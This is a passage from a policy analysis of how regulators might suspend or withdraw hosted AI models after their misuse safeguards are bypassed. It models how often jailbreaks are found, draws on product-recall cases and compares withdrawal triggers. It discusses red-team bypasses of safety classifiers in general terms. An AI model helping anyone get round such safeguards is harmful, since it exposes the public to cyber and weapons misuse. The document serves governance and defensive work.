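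Adding layers reduces such errors. If two layers each missed 1% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both. In practice the mistakes are probably related, since a strange wording that gets past one layer may get past the other too.

A wider safety margin also catches more dangerous requests, but it causes the most trouble for legitimate users in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers may ask for the same thing. The January system could be strict about weapons questions because few people have a harmless reason to ask them.

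Attackers can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 attempts and over 99% after 50,000. For comparison, participants in Anthropic's public bounty had two successes in about 100,000 attempts, and both were narrow.

This probability approaches 1 as n grows, for any p above zero. This mathematical result assumes that p never falls to zero and that attackers can keep trying without limit. A developer can partly undermine these assumptions by fixing weaknesses between attempts and closing suspicious accounts. The result also does not prove that any particular safeguard has a weakness, that the weakness is universal, or that the answers would help anyone do harm. Hayum's informal argument about learned boundaries gives a reason to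 think a weakness is likely, but does not prove that one exists.

Anthropic compares bypasses to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which no program is immune to, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix. A programmer can often correct the faulty line, while a developer who retrains a classifier on one bypass has to hope that the classifier also learns to recognise variations of it.

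### From hours of testing to months on the market

A withdrawal rule operates in calendar time, so it has to account for both the hours of expert work a bypass takes and the hours people spend trying each month. If a bypass takes 600 hours of skilled work on average, and attackers and testers together put in 300 hours a month, they will find a new one about every two months. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

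If bypasses arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, the chance that none arrives by time t is e^(−λt), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). At an average of one every two months, λ is 0.5 per month, so the chance of at least one bypass within 12 months is 1 − e^(−6), or about 99.8%.

| Average wait for a bypass | Chance within three months | Chance within a year | Chance within a year for at least one of five such models |
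|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 78% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| Two years | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| 80 months | 4% | 14% | 53% |

If a rule withdrew a model permanently after any bypass, the average time to the first bypass would also be the model's average time on the market. The rule would in effect be a delayed ban, since it would allow the release and then reverse it at an unpredictable date. Even if each model lasted two years on average, a regulator overseeing five of them would have to order the first withdrawal after about five months on average.

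Letting the model return after a patch makes the rule milder, but the wait for the next bypass then starts over. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. If every suspension lasted that long and a new bypass arrived two months after each return, users would be without the model about a quarter of the time. If each new bypass took two years to arrive, they would be without it 2.5% of the time.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that models fail independently. The rate may fall as developers fix the easiest weaknesses, or jump when somebody invents a better method of attack. Such a method could also work on several companies' models at once. In that case the 92% for five models is too high, because their failures would tend to happen together, but a regulator might have to withdraw all five in the same week.

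The rate also depends on how hard people look. A developer that pays for thousands of hours of outside testing will learn of more bypasses than one that does little testing. If each discovered bypass could lead to the model's withdrawal, the rule would penalise the developers who test most, unless it treated weaknesses differently when developers found and fixed them themselves.

Developers can answer that they partly control λ. In AISI's biology comparison, the better-defended system took about 40 times as much expert effort to bypass. If attackers spent the same number of hours, a 40-fold improvement would lengthen a two-month wait to 80 months and cut the chance of a bypass within a year from 99.8% to 14%. The developer would probably replace the model before the 80 months were up. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within three months of Fable 5. An "any bypass" rule would still be strict then,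 but most models would never trigger it.

Making bypasses hard to produce also protects people after the first one is found. Anthropic said it aimed to keep bypasses of Fable 5 either narrow or very hard to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still stop an attacker who has completed one of them. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models, and admits that this hinders some legitimate users.

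AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. But most of this benefit disappears if an expert publishes a bypass that others can copy. A novice would struggle to do the seven hours of specialist work needed to develop a bypass, but may need only minutes to copy a published one.

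The 40-fold improvement was in biology, and the evidence for cybersecurity is less encouraging. AISI found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 in six hours and a partial bypass of Fable 5 in a few hours. Anthropic expects many minor bypasses of Fable 5 even if nobody finds a universal one. A rule triggered by any bypass would therefore probably lead to the withdrawal of cyber-capable models within weeks or months of release, while a rule triggered only by universal bypasses could leave a well-defended model on sale for much longer.

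## How product law treats a safeguard that others defeat

Thieves, drug users and gun owners also get past protections that manufacturers build into ordinary products. In one US case a regulator had the product removed, in another a state banned new sales, and in a third a regulator left millions of cars on the road without a recall. All three are useful precedents for AI, although a hosted model differs from a car or a pill in ways that affect the choice of remedy.

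### The recall tests

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for consumer goods, acts against what the law calls a "substantial product hazard". According to the CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2016), a product can qualify if it breaks a safety rule and so creates a substantial risk of injury, or if it has a defect that creates such a risk because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk, or other factors. A small fault in millions of toasters or a deadly one in a few hundred could therefore qualify.

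Misuse by the customer makes it harder to decide whether a product is defective. In a notice of proposed rule changes titled *Consumer Product Safety Act*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) listed factors to weigh, including the role of misuse, whether the maker could foresee it, how obvious the risk is, and how well warnings reduce it. *The Misuse of Product Misuse* (2019), an article by a CPSC commissioner and a law professor, examines the commission's duties regarding "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Bypasses of AI safeguards are highly foreseeable, since Anthropic itself expects many minor ones.

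The commission's notice also describes an earlier threshold, for reporting. A firm must report once its information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which *could* create a substantial hazard. This duty applies before anyone has established that the hazard exists, and a report does not commit the commission to a recall. There was no comparable separation between reporting and action in June 2026, when officials ordered a suspension about a day after hearing of Amazon's finding.

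The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if a vehicle fails a federal safety standard or has a safety defect. The second ground depends on whether there is an "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of a vehicle, a phrase that Recall Masters' *NHTSA’s Recall Process* quotes from the US Code. The remedy is usually a free repair, so most car recalls resemble a patch more than a withdrawal. NHTSA's *Vehicle safety issue we want to hear from you* confirms that the duty to provide a remedy covers software faults as well as mechanical ones. The agency administered nearly 900 recalls in 2020, affecting more than 55 million vehicles and other items of equipment.

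FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* defines the agency's three recall classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to harm anyone's health.

A firm can start a recall itself, or the FDA can request one. The FDA can also order a recall where a statute allows it, though it says it has rarely needed to do so for medical devices. Anthropic and its partners are working on a comparable severity scale for bypasses, but a scale alone would not have resolved the June dispute. The bypass would belong in something like Class III if Anthropic was right about Amazon's technique, but in Class I if officials were right that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

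### Hyundai and Kia

From 2011 to 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without engine immobilisers, devices that stop an engine from starting without the coded key. Only 26% of their 2015 models had one as standard, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. In 2021, thieves in Milwaukee worked out that they could break open the steering column and start the engine with a USB cable, and a video on TikTok spread the method. Many of the thieves were teenagers, and some were too young to drive legally.

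The thefts led to 132 crashes and 44 deaths reported in the news between June 2021 and October 2023, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised*. The firm was not neutral, since it had petitioned NHTSA for a tougher anti-theft standard, but it published its method and warned that the count was probably incomplete.

In April 2023, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and more than a dozen other attorneys general asked NHTSA to force a recall on both legal grounds. They argued that these cars did not meet the federal anti-theft standard, which requires a starting system that prevents normal activation of the engine once the driver removes the key. They also argued that a car a young teenager could start and drive away had a defect that posed an unreasonable risk.

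NHTSA refused in June. Cem Hatipoglu, its acting associate director for enforcement, wrote that the standard did not require an immobiliser and that its test procedure did not account for "actions taken by criminal actors" to break open the steering column. He attributed the danger to unsafe driving by an unauthorised person who had first done significant damage to the car. In January 2024 the agency told an Austin news station that the matter involved "intentional criminal conduct under the purview of law enforcement authorities" (quoted in Kane, Liberman and Black, 2024, *NHTSA's (Not/Can't Be) On It*).

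Hatipoglu's reading of the test procedure was accurate. According to Safety Research & Strategies, the tester sits in the car without the key and tries to start it, which makes the test almost impossible to fail. But Kane and colleagues point out that the government introduced the standard in 1968 because casual thieves were stealing cars and endangering other people on the road. They also found that NHTSA's laboratory instructions allow testers to depart from the written procedure. The agency could probably have tested the cars more realistically.

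His answer on the defect is harder to assess because it concerns causation. The thief's driving caused the crashes, but a 14-year-old had the car only because it lacked an immobiliser. The statutory phrase "because of the design" does not settle whether a design can count as a cause when a criminal exploits it. NHTSA decided that in this case it could not, or at least not enough to justify a recall.

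Hyundai and Kia offered repairs without a recall. From February 2023 they installed software that prevented the engine from starting without a key in the ignition, and they gave steering-wheel locks to owners whose cars could not take the update. Hyundai said all its cars met the federal anti-theft requirements, according to KARE 11's *Feds decline Kia, Hyundai recall despite wave of deadly thefts* (2023). An owner who spoke to the station preferred a recall because then "they have to tell everybody".

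Hyundai and Kia's anti-theft software update helped, but not enough. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared insurance claims for cars with and without the update, controlling for factors such as model, state and driver's age. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before finding that they would not start. Owners who got the update may also have been more careful in other ways, so some of the drop in theft claims may not be due to the software.

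The update worked only if the driver had locked the doors with the key fob or the key. Kane and colleagues describe an owner in Omaha who recovered his daughter's stolen car and then started it himself with a USB cable, even though it had the update. In December 2023 the companies announced a metal ignition shield for cars that could not take the update.

State attorneys general eventually obtained much of what NHTSA had refused to order. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) describes the companies' settlement with 36 attorneys general, which still needed court approval when it was announced. The companies agreed to fit immobilisers in all future US cars and to offer free ignition protectors, even to owners who already had the software update, which the states alleged thieves could easily bypass. About seven million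 cars were eligible for the protectors, which could cost more than $500 million in total, according to the Reuters estimate in Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia to spend millions fixing anti-theft technology*.

Some judges also saw the criminals' role differently. In June 2025 a divided federal appeals court allowed cities in Ohio and Wisconsin to pursue negligence claims against Kia and Hyundai (Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025)). For cities in New York, the same court asked the state's highest court whether carmakers owed them any duty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued that being able to foresee other people's crimes should not by itself give a company a duty to prevent them. The parties settled in April 2026, so New York's court never answered.

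### Opana ER

In 2012, Endo changed the formula of Opana ER, its prescription opioid painkiller, to make the drug harder to crush or dissolve for snorting or injecting. The new formula was a safeguard much like a classifier on an AI model, meant to prevent abuse while leaving the drug useful to patients.

People who abused the drug responded by changing their method. *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA found "a significant shift" from snorting to injection after the new formula appeared. Injection was more dangerous because it was associated with the spread of HIV and hepatitis C. In March 2017, the agency's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the reformulated drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, according to UPI (2017).

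The FDA asked Endo to remove the drug that June. The FDA (2017) said it had never before taken steps to remove an opioid on the market because of abuse. HealthDay's *FDA asks maker of opioid painkiller opana ER to pull drug* (2017) reports that the agency would have withdrawn its approval if Endo had refused. Endo agreed within a month.

FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency would act when an opioid's risks outweighed its benefits "not only for its intended patient population" but also because of possible misuse and abuse (MDedge's *FDA asks drug maker to shelve Opana ER*). Unlike NHTSA, which had treated misconduct by outsiders as a matter for the police, the FDA counted it among the product's risks, even though patients who took the drug as prescribed would lose it.

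The new formula may well have reduced snorting, which was one of its purposes, and still have made the overall harm worse. This kind of failure is easy to overlook. A patch that blocks one way of bypassing an AI model's safeguards could likewise push attackers towards a more dangerous one.

### California's convertible pistols

Some semi-automatic pistols, most notably Glocks, become machine guns when someone attaches a small device called a switch, which Glock neither sells nor endorses. *California Becomes 1st State to Outlaw Sale of Glock, Similar Semi-Auto Pistols* (2025), from the trade site Guns.com, reports that an imported or 3D-printed switch costs under $20 and that the federal firearms agency claims to have encountered over 30,000 of them in five years.

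California responded with Assembly Bill 1127, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It bars licensed dealers from selling a "semiautomatic machinegun-convertible pistol", which the statute defines partly by the shape of a part in the trigger mechanism (AccurateShooter's *New California Law Bans Sale of Glock Handguns*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025) adds that the bill requires gun companies to take reasonable measures to prevent people from installing converters.

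The ban covers dealers' new sales and is not a recall. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California bans Glock-style handguns from commercial sale* reports that its immediate effect on consumers is limited to shops. Dealers may still supply the police and the military. Anthropic and the Commerce Department both similarly distinguished trusted users from the public with Mythos 5.

Guns.com complains that the law would not accept a simple block, moulded into the pistol by its maker, to keep a switch from fitting, and concludes that legislators mainly wanted to ban a popular kind of gun. A possible safety reason for rejecting the block is that an owner might be able to cut it away, but the objection is fair if such a block would work. The US Justice Department sued at once, according to the Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect* (2026),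 and a separate lawsuit challenges the ban as a violation of the constitutional right to bear arms.

### What decided the cases

| | Hyundai and Kia | Opana ER | Convertible pistols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defeats the protection | Thieves | People who abuse the drug | Mostly people who have the gun |
| How they do it | A screwdriver and a USB cable | Injecting instead of snorting | A switch costing under $20 |
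| Available fix | Immobilisers, standard in most other cars | None found; the new formula was the attempted fix | A different trigger design |
| Who decided | A regulator, then states through a settlement | A regulator, after a vote by advisers | A legislature |
| Result | Repairs without a recall | Removal from the market | Ban on dealers' new sales |

The safeguards on a car and a pistol were both easy to defeat, but the authorities treated the two products differently, so ease of defeat did not determine the results. Neither did the fact that someone else committed the harm. NHTSA gave that as a reason not to act, but the FDA and California's legislature acted despite it, and the states still made Hyundai and Kia pay for repairs.

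Whether a fix was available seems to have mattered more. With the cars, a known and inexpensive part would have prevented most of the thefts, so the argument was about who should pay for it. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Seeks New York Court of Appeals’ Guidance* reports that the trial court considered fitting anti-theft technology a relatively minor burden. With Opana ER, a fix had already been tried and had led to a worse form of abuse. The FDA then had to decide whether the drug was worth keeping on the market with the problem unsolved.

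The legal test mattered too. The FDA could weigh the drug's total benefits against its total risks, including abuse. NHTSA relied on a standard whose test did not include an attempted theft. An AI rule could easily have the same gap. If it required a model to resist only publicly known bypasses, Fable 5 would probably have passed, even though it was weak against experts who developed new ones.

### How far the comparison with AI extends

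The strongest parallel is about responsibility. If a company can foresee that people will defeat its safeguard, their criminal intent is a poor reason for the company to do nothing. This supports a duty on AI developers to look for and repair bypasses, but it gives much less support to withdrawing models, because Hyundai and Kia owners kept their cars throughout.

The car thefts also suggest that a weakness can be harmless for years. Hyundai and Kia had sold the vulnerable cars since 2011, but the Highway Loss Data Institute found that theft claims were close to the national average before 2020. The rate became extremely high after the method spread online. Publication may matter as much for an AI bypass, though a skilled attacker could find one independently.

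A hosted model differs most from a car in how it is repaired. By December 2024, 22 months after the software update became available, Hyundai had installed it in only 41% of eligible cars. Fable 5's users got the new classifier without having to visit a dealer or remember to use a key fob. A patch is therefore a much better remedy for a hosted model than for a car, which weakens the case for withdrawing a model that can be patched.

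AI models are much easier to withdraw than cars. A regulator that wanted nearly nine million cars off the road would have to deal with owners who need them to get to work, and that difficulty makes vehicle regulators cautious about drastic remedies. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to get Fable 5 switched off, so an AI rule would have to ensure that caution in some other way.

The CPSC's factors also work less well for a hosted model. Two of them, the pattern of the defect and the number of defective units, help distinguish one bad batch of toasters from a fault in the whole range. But users of a hosted model all share the same model, usually with the same safeguards, so a bypass normally affects all of them at once. That leaves the severity of the risk as almost the only factor that can distinguish a trivial bypass from a dangerous one.

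An AI model's benefits and risks are also harder to weigh than a drug's. The FDA's advisers were judging one drug used for pain, and they still split 18 to 8. Fable 5 was useful for writing software, studying, office work and many other tasks, and no committee could list all the benefits that a suspension would take away. A regulator could simplify the question by considering only the capability that a bypass exposes, such as writing exploits, and restricting only that, though this would hinder defenders to some extent. The FDA could not do the same with Opana ER because it had no way to keep the pill on sale while preventing people from injecting it.

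The last difference is that no inspection can certify that a model has no bypass, whereas an inspector can open a steering column to see whether a car has an immobiliser, and a dealer in California can check a pistol's trigger mechanism. However, a car with an immobiliser can still be stolen, and the states asked Hyundai and Kia only for "industry-standard" protection. An AI regulator could likewise require a certain level of resistance, for example that a team of experts fails to find a universal bypass in a fixed number of hours. It would have to repeat the test as attacks improved, because a model that passed in January might fail in June, even if unchanged.

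## What should trigger a withdrawal

A regulator could use a resistance test of that kind to decide whether a model may go on sale. It would need a different rule for when someone reports a bypass of a model already in use, and few such rules exist. Developers' safety frameworks contain what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", which prescribe a response when a model reaches a certain level of capability, not when somebody gets past its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these documents, found one that mentions "full market removal" as a last resort, but criticised it for not specifying the trigger. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports a similar criticism from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who says the US government has enormous power over the leading models but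 no coherent standard for using it.

There are seven main candidates for a trigger. We can compare them using a hypothetical hosted model that is better at cyberattacks than any other on the market, and five reports that its safeguards were bypassed.

| Finding | What the bypass gives | Who has it | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flaws in ordinary web code, which weaker public models also find | Anyone who reads the tester's blog | Six weeks, because a quick fix would block ordinary debugging |
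| B | One working attack on software that runs water pumps, which no other model or tool can produce | Members of a small hacking forum | Ten days |
| C | Nearly all the cyber help that the safeguards should block | One trusted tester and the developer | Four days |
| D | The same as C | Anyone, because the tester posted it online | No known fix |
| E | A script for stealing customer records, which weaker public models also write | A gang that used it to rob one small shop | Two days |

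Suppose also that the water companies in B need a month to repair their software. A sensible regulator would then suspend the model for B and D, because attackers could get dangerous help they could not get elsewhere, and the developer could not stop them in time. If the regulator suspended it for A or E, attackers could easily replace whatever they lost. In C, the fix will probably arrive before anyone else learns of the technique. People could reasonably disagree about these answers, especially B.

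### Any bypass, or only a universal one

Under the strictest trigger, a regulator would withdraw a model whenever anyone shows that a prompt gets an answer its safeguards should have blocked. This rule is easy to apply, since the regulator could check a report in an afternoon without measuring how dangerous the answer was. It also addresses the worry officials raised in June that a small bypass may be the visible part of a larger one. But the regulator would withdraw the model for all five findings, including A, C and E, and any company with a patient tester could get a competitor's product taken off the market.

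A narrower trigger requires a definition of "universal". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict one, which yields this wording: "Withdraw the model when a single, easily repeated technique gets the answers that the model would give without safeguards." Breadth matters because many attacks have several steps, and a narrow bypass may help with only one of them.

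Under this trigger, the regulator would correctly ignore A and E and act on D. But it would also withdraw the model for C, although the fix is four days away, and would do nothing about B. A developer could also argue that a technique that works on 90% of blocked requests does not work on all of them, so the rule would have to state a percentage and a fixed set of requests for testing.

### Uplift over other available models

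An uplift trigger could read: "Withdraw the model when a bypass gives attackers serious help that no other model or tool available to them on that date would give." This rule gives the right result in B, where a single answer is dangerous, and in A and E, where attackers have other sources. It would still cause a needless withdrawal in C, because it doesn't account for who knows the technique or how soon a fix will come.

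Uplift is also harder to establish than breadth, because evaluators have to run the same tasks on the other models, including some tasks that the weaker models fail. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this comparison but acknowledges that most current evaluations don't make it systematically.

### A bypass left unfixed

Clymer and colleagues also give the clearest published deadline. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing its model after release. If the estimated risk is heading above a set limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. They call the one-month period arbitrary. Used as a trigger on its own, the deadline would require withdrawing the model if its developer has not blocked a confirmed bypass within 30 days of the report.

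This encourages developers to repair bypasses quickly, and users keep the model in the meantime. But a deadline alone applies equally to harmless and dangerous bypasses. In A, the developer would have to choose between losing the model and rushing out a crude fix that stops programmers from debugging their code. In B, the developer would easily meet the deadline, but the forum's members would have ten days in which they could attack the pumps. In D, the regulator would act only after the technique had been public for a month. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow where a universal bypass could lead to large-scale harm within days.

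### Actual harm and imminent catastrophe

Another approach is to withdraw the model only when investigators confirm that someone has used a bypass to cause harm. Microsoft (2024) offers some support for this, arguing that severity should depend on the consequences of the whole event rather than on the jailbreak technique itself. In its example, a harmful answer shown to one user is a limited incident, while a bypass that makes a system carry out automated actions is more serious.

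The advantage is that nobody has to predict anything. But the regulator would do nothing about B or D until an attack succeeded and harmed someone. It would also withdraw the model over the robbery of one shop, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will eventually be used in some small crime.

Requiring a minimum level of harm would remove that last problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would let the government intervene after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill's threshold applies to unintended conduct by an AI system, not to criminals who bypass its safeguards. A regulator using a threshold that high would ignore E but still act too late on B and D. Anthropic has promised that for the most severe bypasses, such as one in active use to devastate power grids or banks, it will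 start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. This is a promise to repair the safeguards, not to withdraw the model.

The regulator could act earlier if the trigger read: "Withdraw the model when evidence shows that someone is about to use a bypass to kill many people or disable an essential service." Hardly anyone would object to a withdrawal in that situation, but the situation is difficult to recognise. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdown systems with those in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A plant's engineers can specify a dangerous pressure in advance, but the regulator has no comparable way to measure how close someone is to attacking a power grid.

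The catastrophe trigger would not cover B or D if read strictly, because nobody has seen a plan for an attack, but a loose reading would let a worried official withdraw the model over any of the five. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the bill's shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He was arguing against the bill, but his warning applies most strongly to a trigger this vague.

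### A broken safety claim

The last candidate rule would require withdrawing a model when tests show that a safety claim its developer published is false. This seems fair, because the developer chose the standard and its customers relied on it. After the June suspension, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, provided no unique offensive capabilities. If the developer of the imaginary model had made the same claim, B, C and D would each disprove it, but A and E would not.

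If the developer had claimed only that testers found no universal bypass before release, none of the five findings would contradict the claim, and the regulator would have no grounds to act even on D. Developers who make clear promises are therefore more likely to face a withdrawal under this trigger, so their lawyers would soon persuade them to make vague ones.

Developers can also revise their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, records one developer that replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its rule for high-risk models. The developer disclosed the change in its change log, but the new rule was still weaker. A regulator could hold each model to the claims in force on its release date. It could also prescribe a minimum claim, but the standard would then be the regulator's rather than the developer's.

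### How the triggers compare

A "yes" in this table means that the regulator would withdraw the model.

| Trigger | A | B | C | D | E | Needless withdrawals | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bypass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Universal bypass | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Uplift | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Unfixed after 30 days | Yes | No | No | Late | No | 1 | 2 |
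| Actual harm | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Imminent catastrophe, read strictly | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | 2 |
| False claim of "no unique capabilities" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |

The late withdrawal in D counts as a missed danger because attackers would have had a month to use the bypass.

The totals give each finding equal weight, but Anthropic expects many minor bypasses and only some harmful ones. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 90 resembled A, four B, three C, one D and two E. The "any bypass" trigger would cause 95 needless withdrawals, the 30-day deadline 90, and the uplift trigger three. These proportions are invented, but any realistic mixture would probably make the "any bypass" trigger and the 30-day deadline look much worse than they do in the table.

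The choice between the uplift and universal triggers depends largely on B. Someone who thinks a single dangerous answer calls only for a patch and a warning to the water companies would count B as a needless withdrawal. The universal trigger would then cause one needless withdrawal and miss no dangers, while the uplift trigger would cause two needless withdrawals. By contrast, Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise a bypass's rating because of one sufficiently severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. That supports a strong response, but not necessarily withdrawal.

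### The moving baseline

The uplift trigger does well in the table, but its results can change even when the model and the bypass stay the same. If a rival released a free model that could write the attack on the water pumps, B would no longer meet the trigger, even though the pumps would be just as vulnerable as before.

Supporters of the uplift standard consider this realistic. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that considering added risk helps keep interventions proportionate. It also calls the build-up of small added risks the "boiling frog" problem.

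Suppose that 2% of attempts at a type of cyberattack succeed without AI, and that each new model, once bypassed, raises the success rate by one percentage point over the best model before it. The rule requires withdrawal only when a bypassed model adds at least two points over the previous best. After five models the success rate has risen from 2% to 7%, yet no bypass has triggered a withdrawal. Critics say such a rule ratchets standards down, since each release makes the next one easier to excuse.

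Developers make the problem worse by choosing different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such inconsistent baselines could let the total risk rise undetected. When the June order arrived, Anthropic used the present-day baseline, saying that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry.

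Competition can also push companies to lower their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company that does so could lead many others to follow at once, or how standards could slip gradually. The paper points out that following a rival's bad example can still add risk, because some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies may take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

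If a regulator can withdraw a model only when it gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, the rule could fail when two rival models have the same capabilities and each has a public universal bypass. The regulator could not withdraw either model, because attackers could get the same help from the other, even though withdrawing both would deprive attackers of a great deal. To avoid this, the rule could treat help as available elsewhere only if people can get it without bypassing another hosted model's safeguards. Help from open-weight models would still count, because no one can take those models back.

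A fixed baseline would avoid the ratchet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk in a scenario where nobody uses language models, and then estimates how much the models add. A rival's new release does not change that baseline. In the example above, a rule with the same two-point limit and a fixed baseline would allow withdrawal of the second model and every later one.

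Uplift over a fixed baseline is not a good test for withdrawing a single model. If a regulator withdrew the fifth model, attackers would turn to the fourth, and their success rate would fall only from 7% to 6%. Uplift over current tools measures the benefit of withdrawing one model, so a regulator should use it for that decision. The regulator should also track uplift over the fixed baseline, because it measures the danger that all the models have added together, which could justify stricter rules for every developer or withdrawing several models at once.

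Current uplift need not be small, either. One argument in the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that there are only three to ten leading developers, so naively dividing the total risk equally among them makes each responsible for between a tenth and a third of it.

### Combining the triggers

The failures in the table suggest a combined rule: "Suspend the model when a bypass gives attackers serious help that they cannot get elsewhere and are likely to get before the developer can block it." Under this rule, a regulator would suspend the model for B and D but not for A, C or E. These decisions are all correct, but that proves little because the five findings differ in exactly the ways the rule takes into account.

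The weakest part is the phrase "likely to obtain it". In C, only one tester and the developer know the technique, but another skilled team might rediscover it, perhaps within hours. Secrecy may protect the public for four days, but relying on it for four months would be unwise. If the fix kept being delayed, the regulator would eventually have to suspend the model.

Each added condition also gives the developer more to dispute. If a regulator is 80% confident that a bypass provides uplift and 80% confident that attackers will obtain it, and the two judgements are independent, it is only 64% confident that both are true. The rule therefore has to state how much confidence it requires, which should be less when the possible harm is greater.

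Whether the combined trigger supports suspending Fable 5 depends on whose account of Amazon's finding is right. On Anthropic's account, the finding resembled A, and the suspension was unnecessary. On the officials' account, a suspension was easier to justify, since the new classifier took more than two weeks to arrive. With a clear trigger, both sides would at least have known which facts to establish.

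Clymer and colleagues go further and combine the factors in one number. They estimate the yearly risk from one kind of attack as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. The integral is therefore the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The model's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model in use minus the risk without it.

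Safeguards reduce p(t), the chance that an attacker has succeeded after t weeks, by slowing the attacker down. Someone who works for 15 weeks, five of them spent getting past the safeguards, has the same chance of success as someone who works for ten weeks with an unprotected model. The developer measures this delay by paying testers to attack the safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year and a successful one does $1 billion of damage. If 0.1% of attempts succeed without the model and 0.15% succeed with it, the model raises expected damage from $10 million a year to $15 million, an uplift of $5 million. A public universal bypass that raised the success rate to 1% would increase the uplift to $90 million. If the limit on uplift were $20 million a year, the developer would have to fix the bypass or restrict access.

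The risk rises to the higher figure gradually, because attackers need time to complete their attempts. In the paper's example simulation, the risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal bypass appears, so a one-month deadline is short enough. Under this approach, the developer in C could simply install its fix, while the developer in D would have to restrict access before the three months were up.

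The method is much less suited to B. It assumes novices who spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and the paper acknowledges that it is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. The paper calls it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warns that very cautious estimates could amount to "crying wolf". The method's main value may be that a regulator can see which assumption a disputed withdrawal depends on.

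CNAS proposes that the government match its response to the assessed risk, from a patch up to cutting off public access, but does not specify how much risk would justify each step.

### Different triggers for biology and cyberattacks

The kind of help that counts as a serious risk differs between weapons and cybersecurity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews what developers require before they count a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a serious risk. Most require evidence that the model would enable non-experts to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The uplift must also be statistically significant and large enough to matter. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic gives its highest score for capability gain to bypasses that produce expert-level work or greatly accelerate experts.

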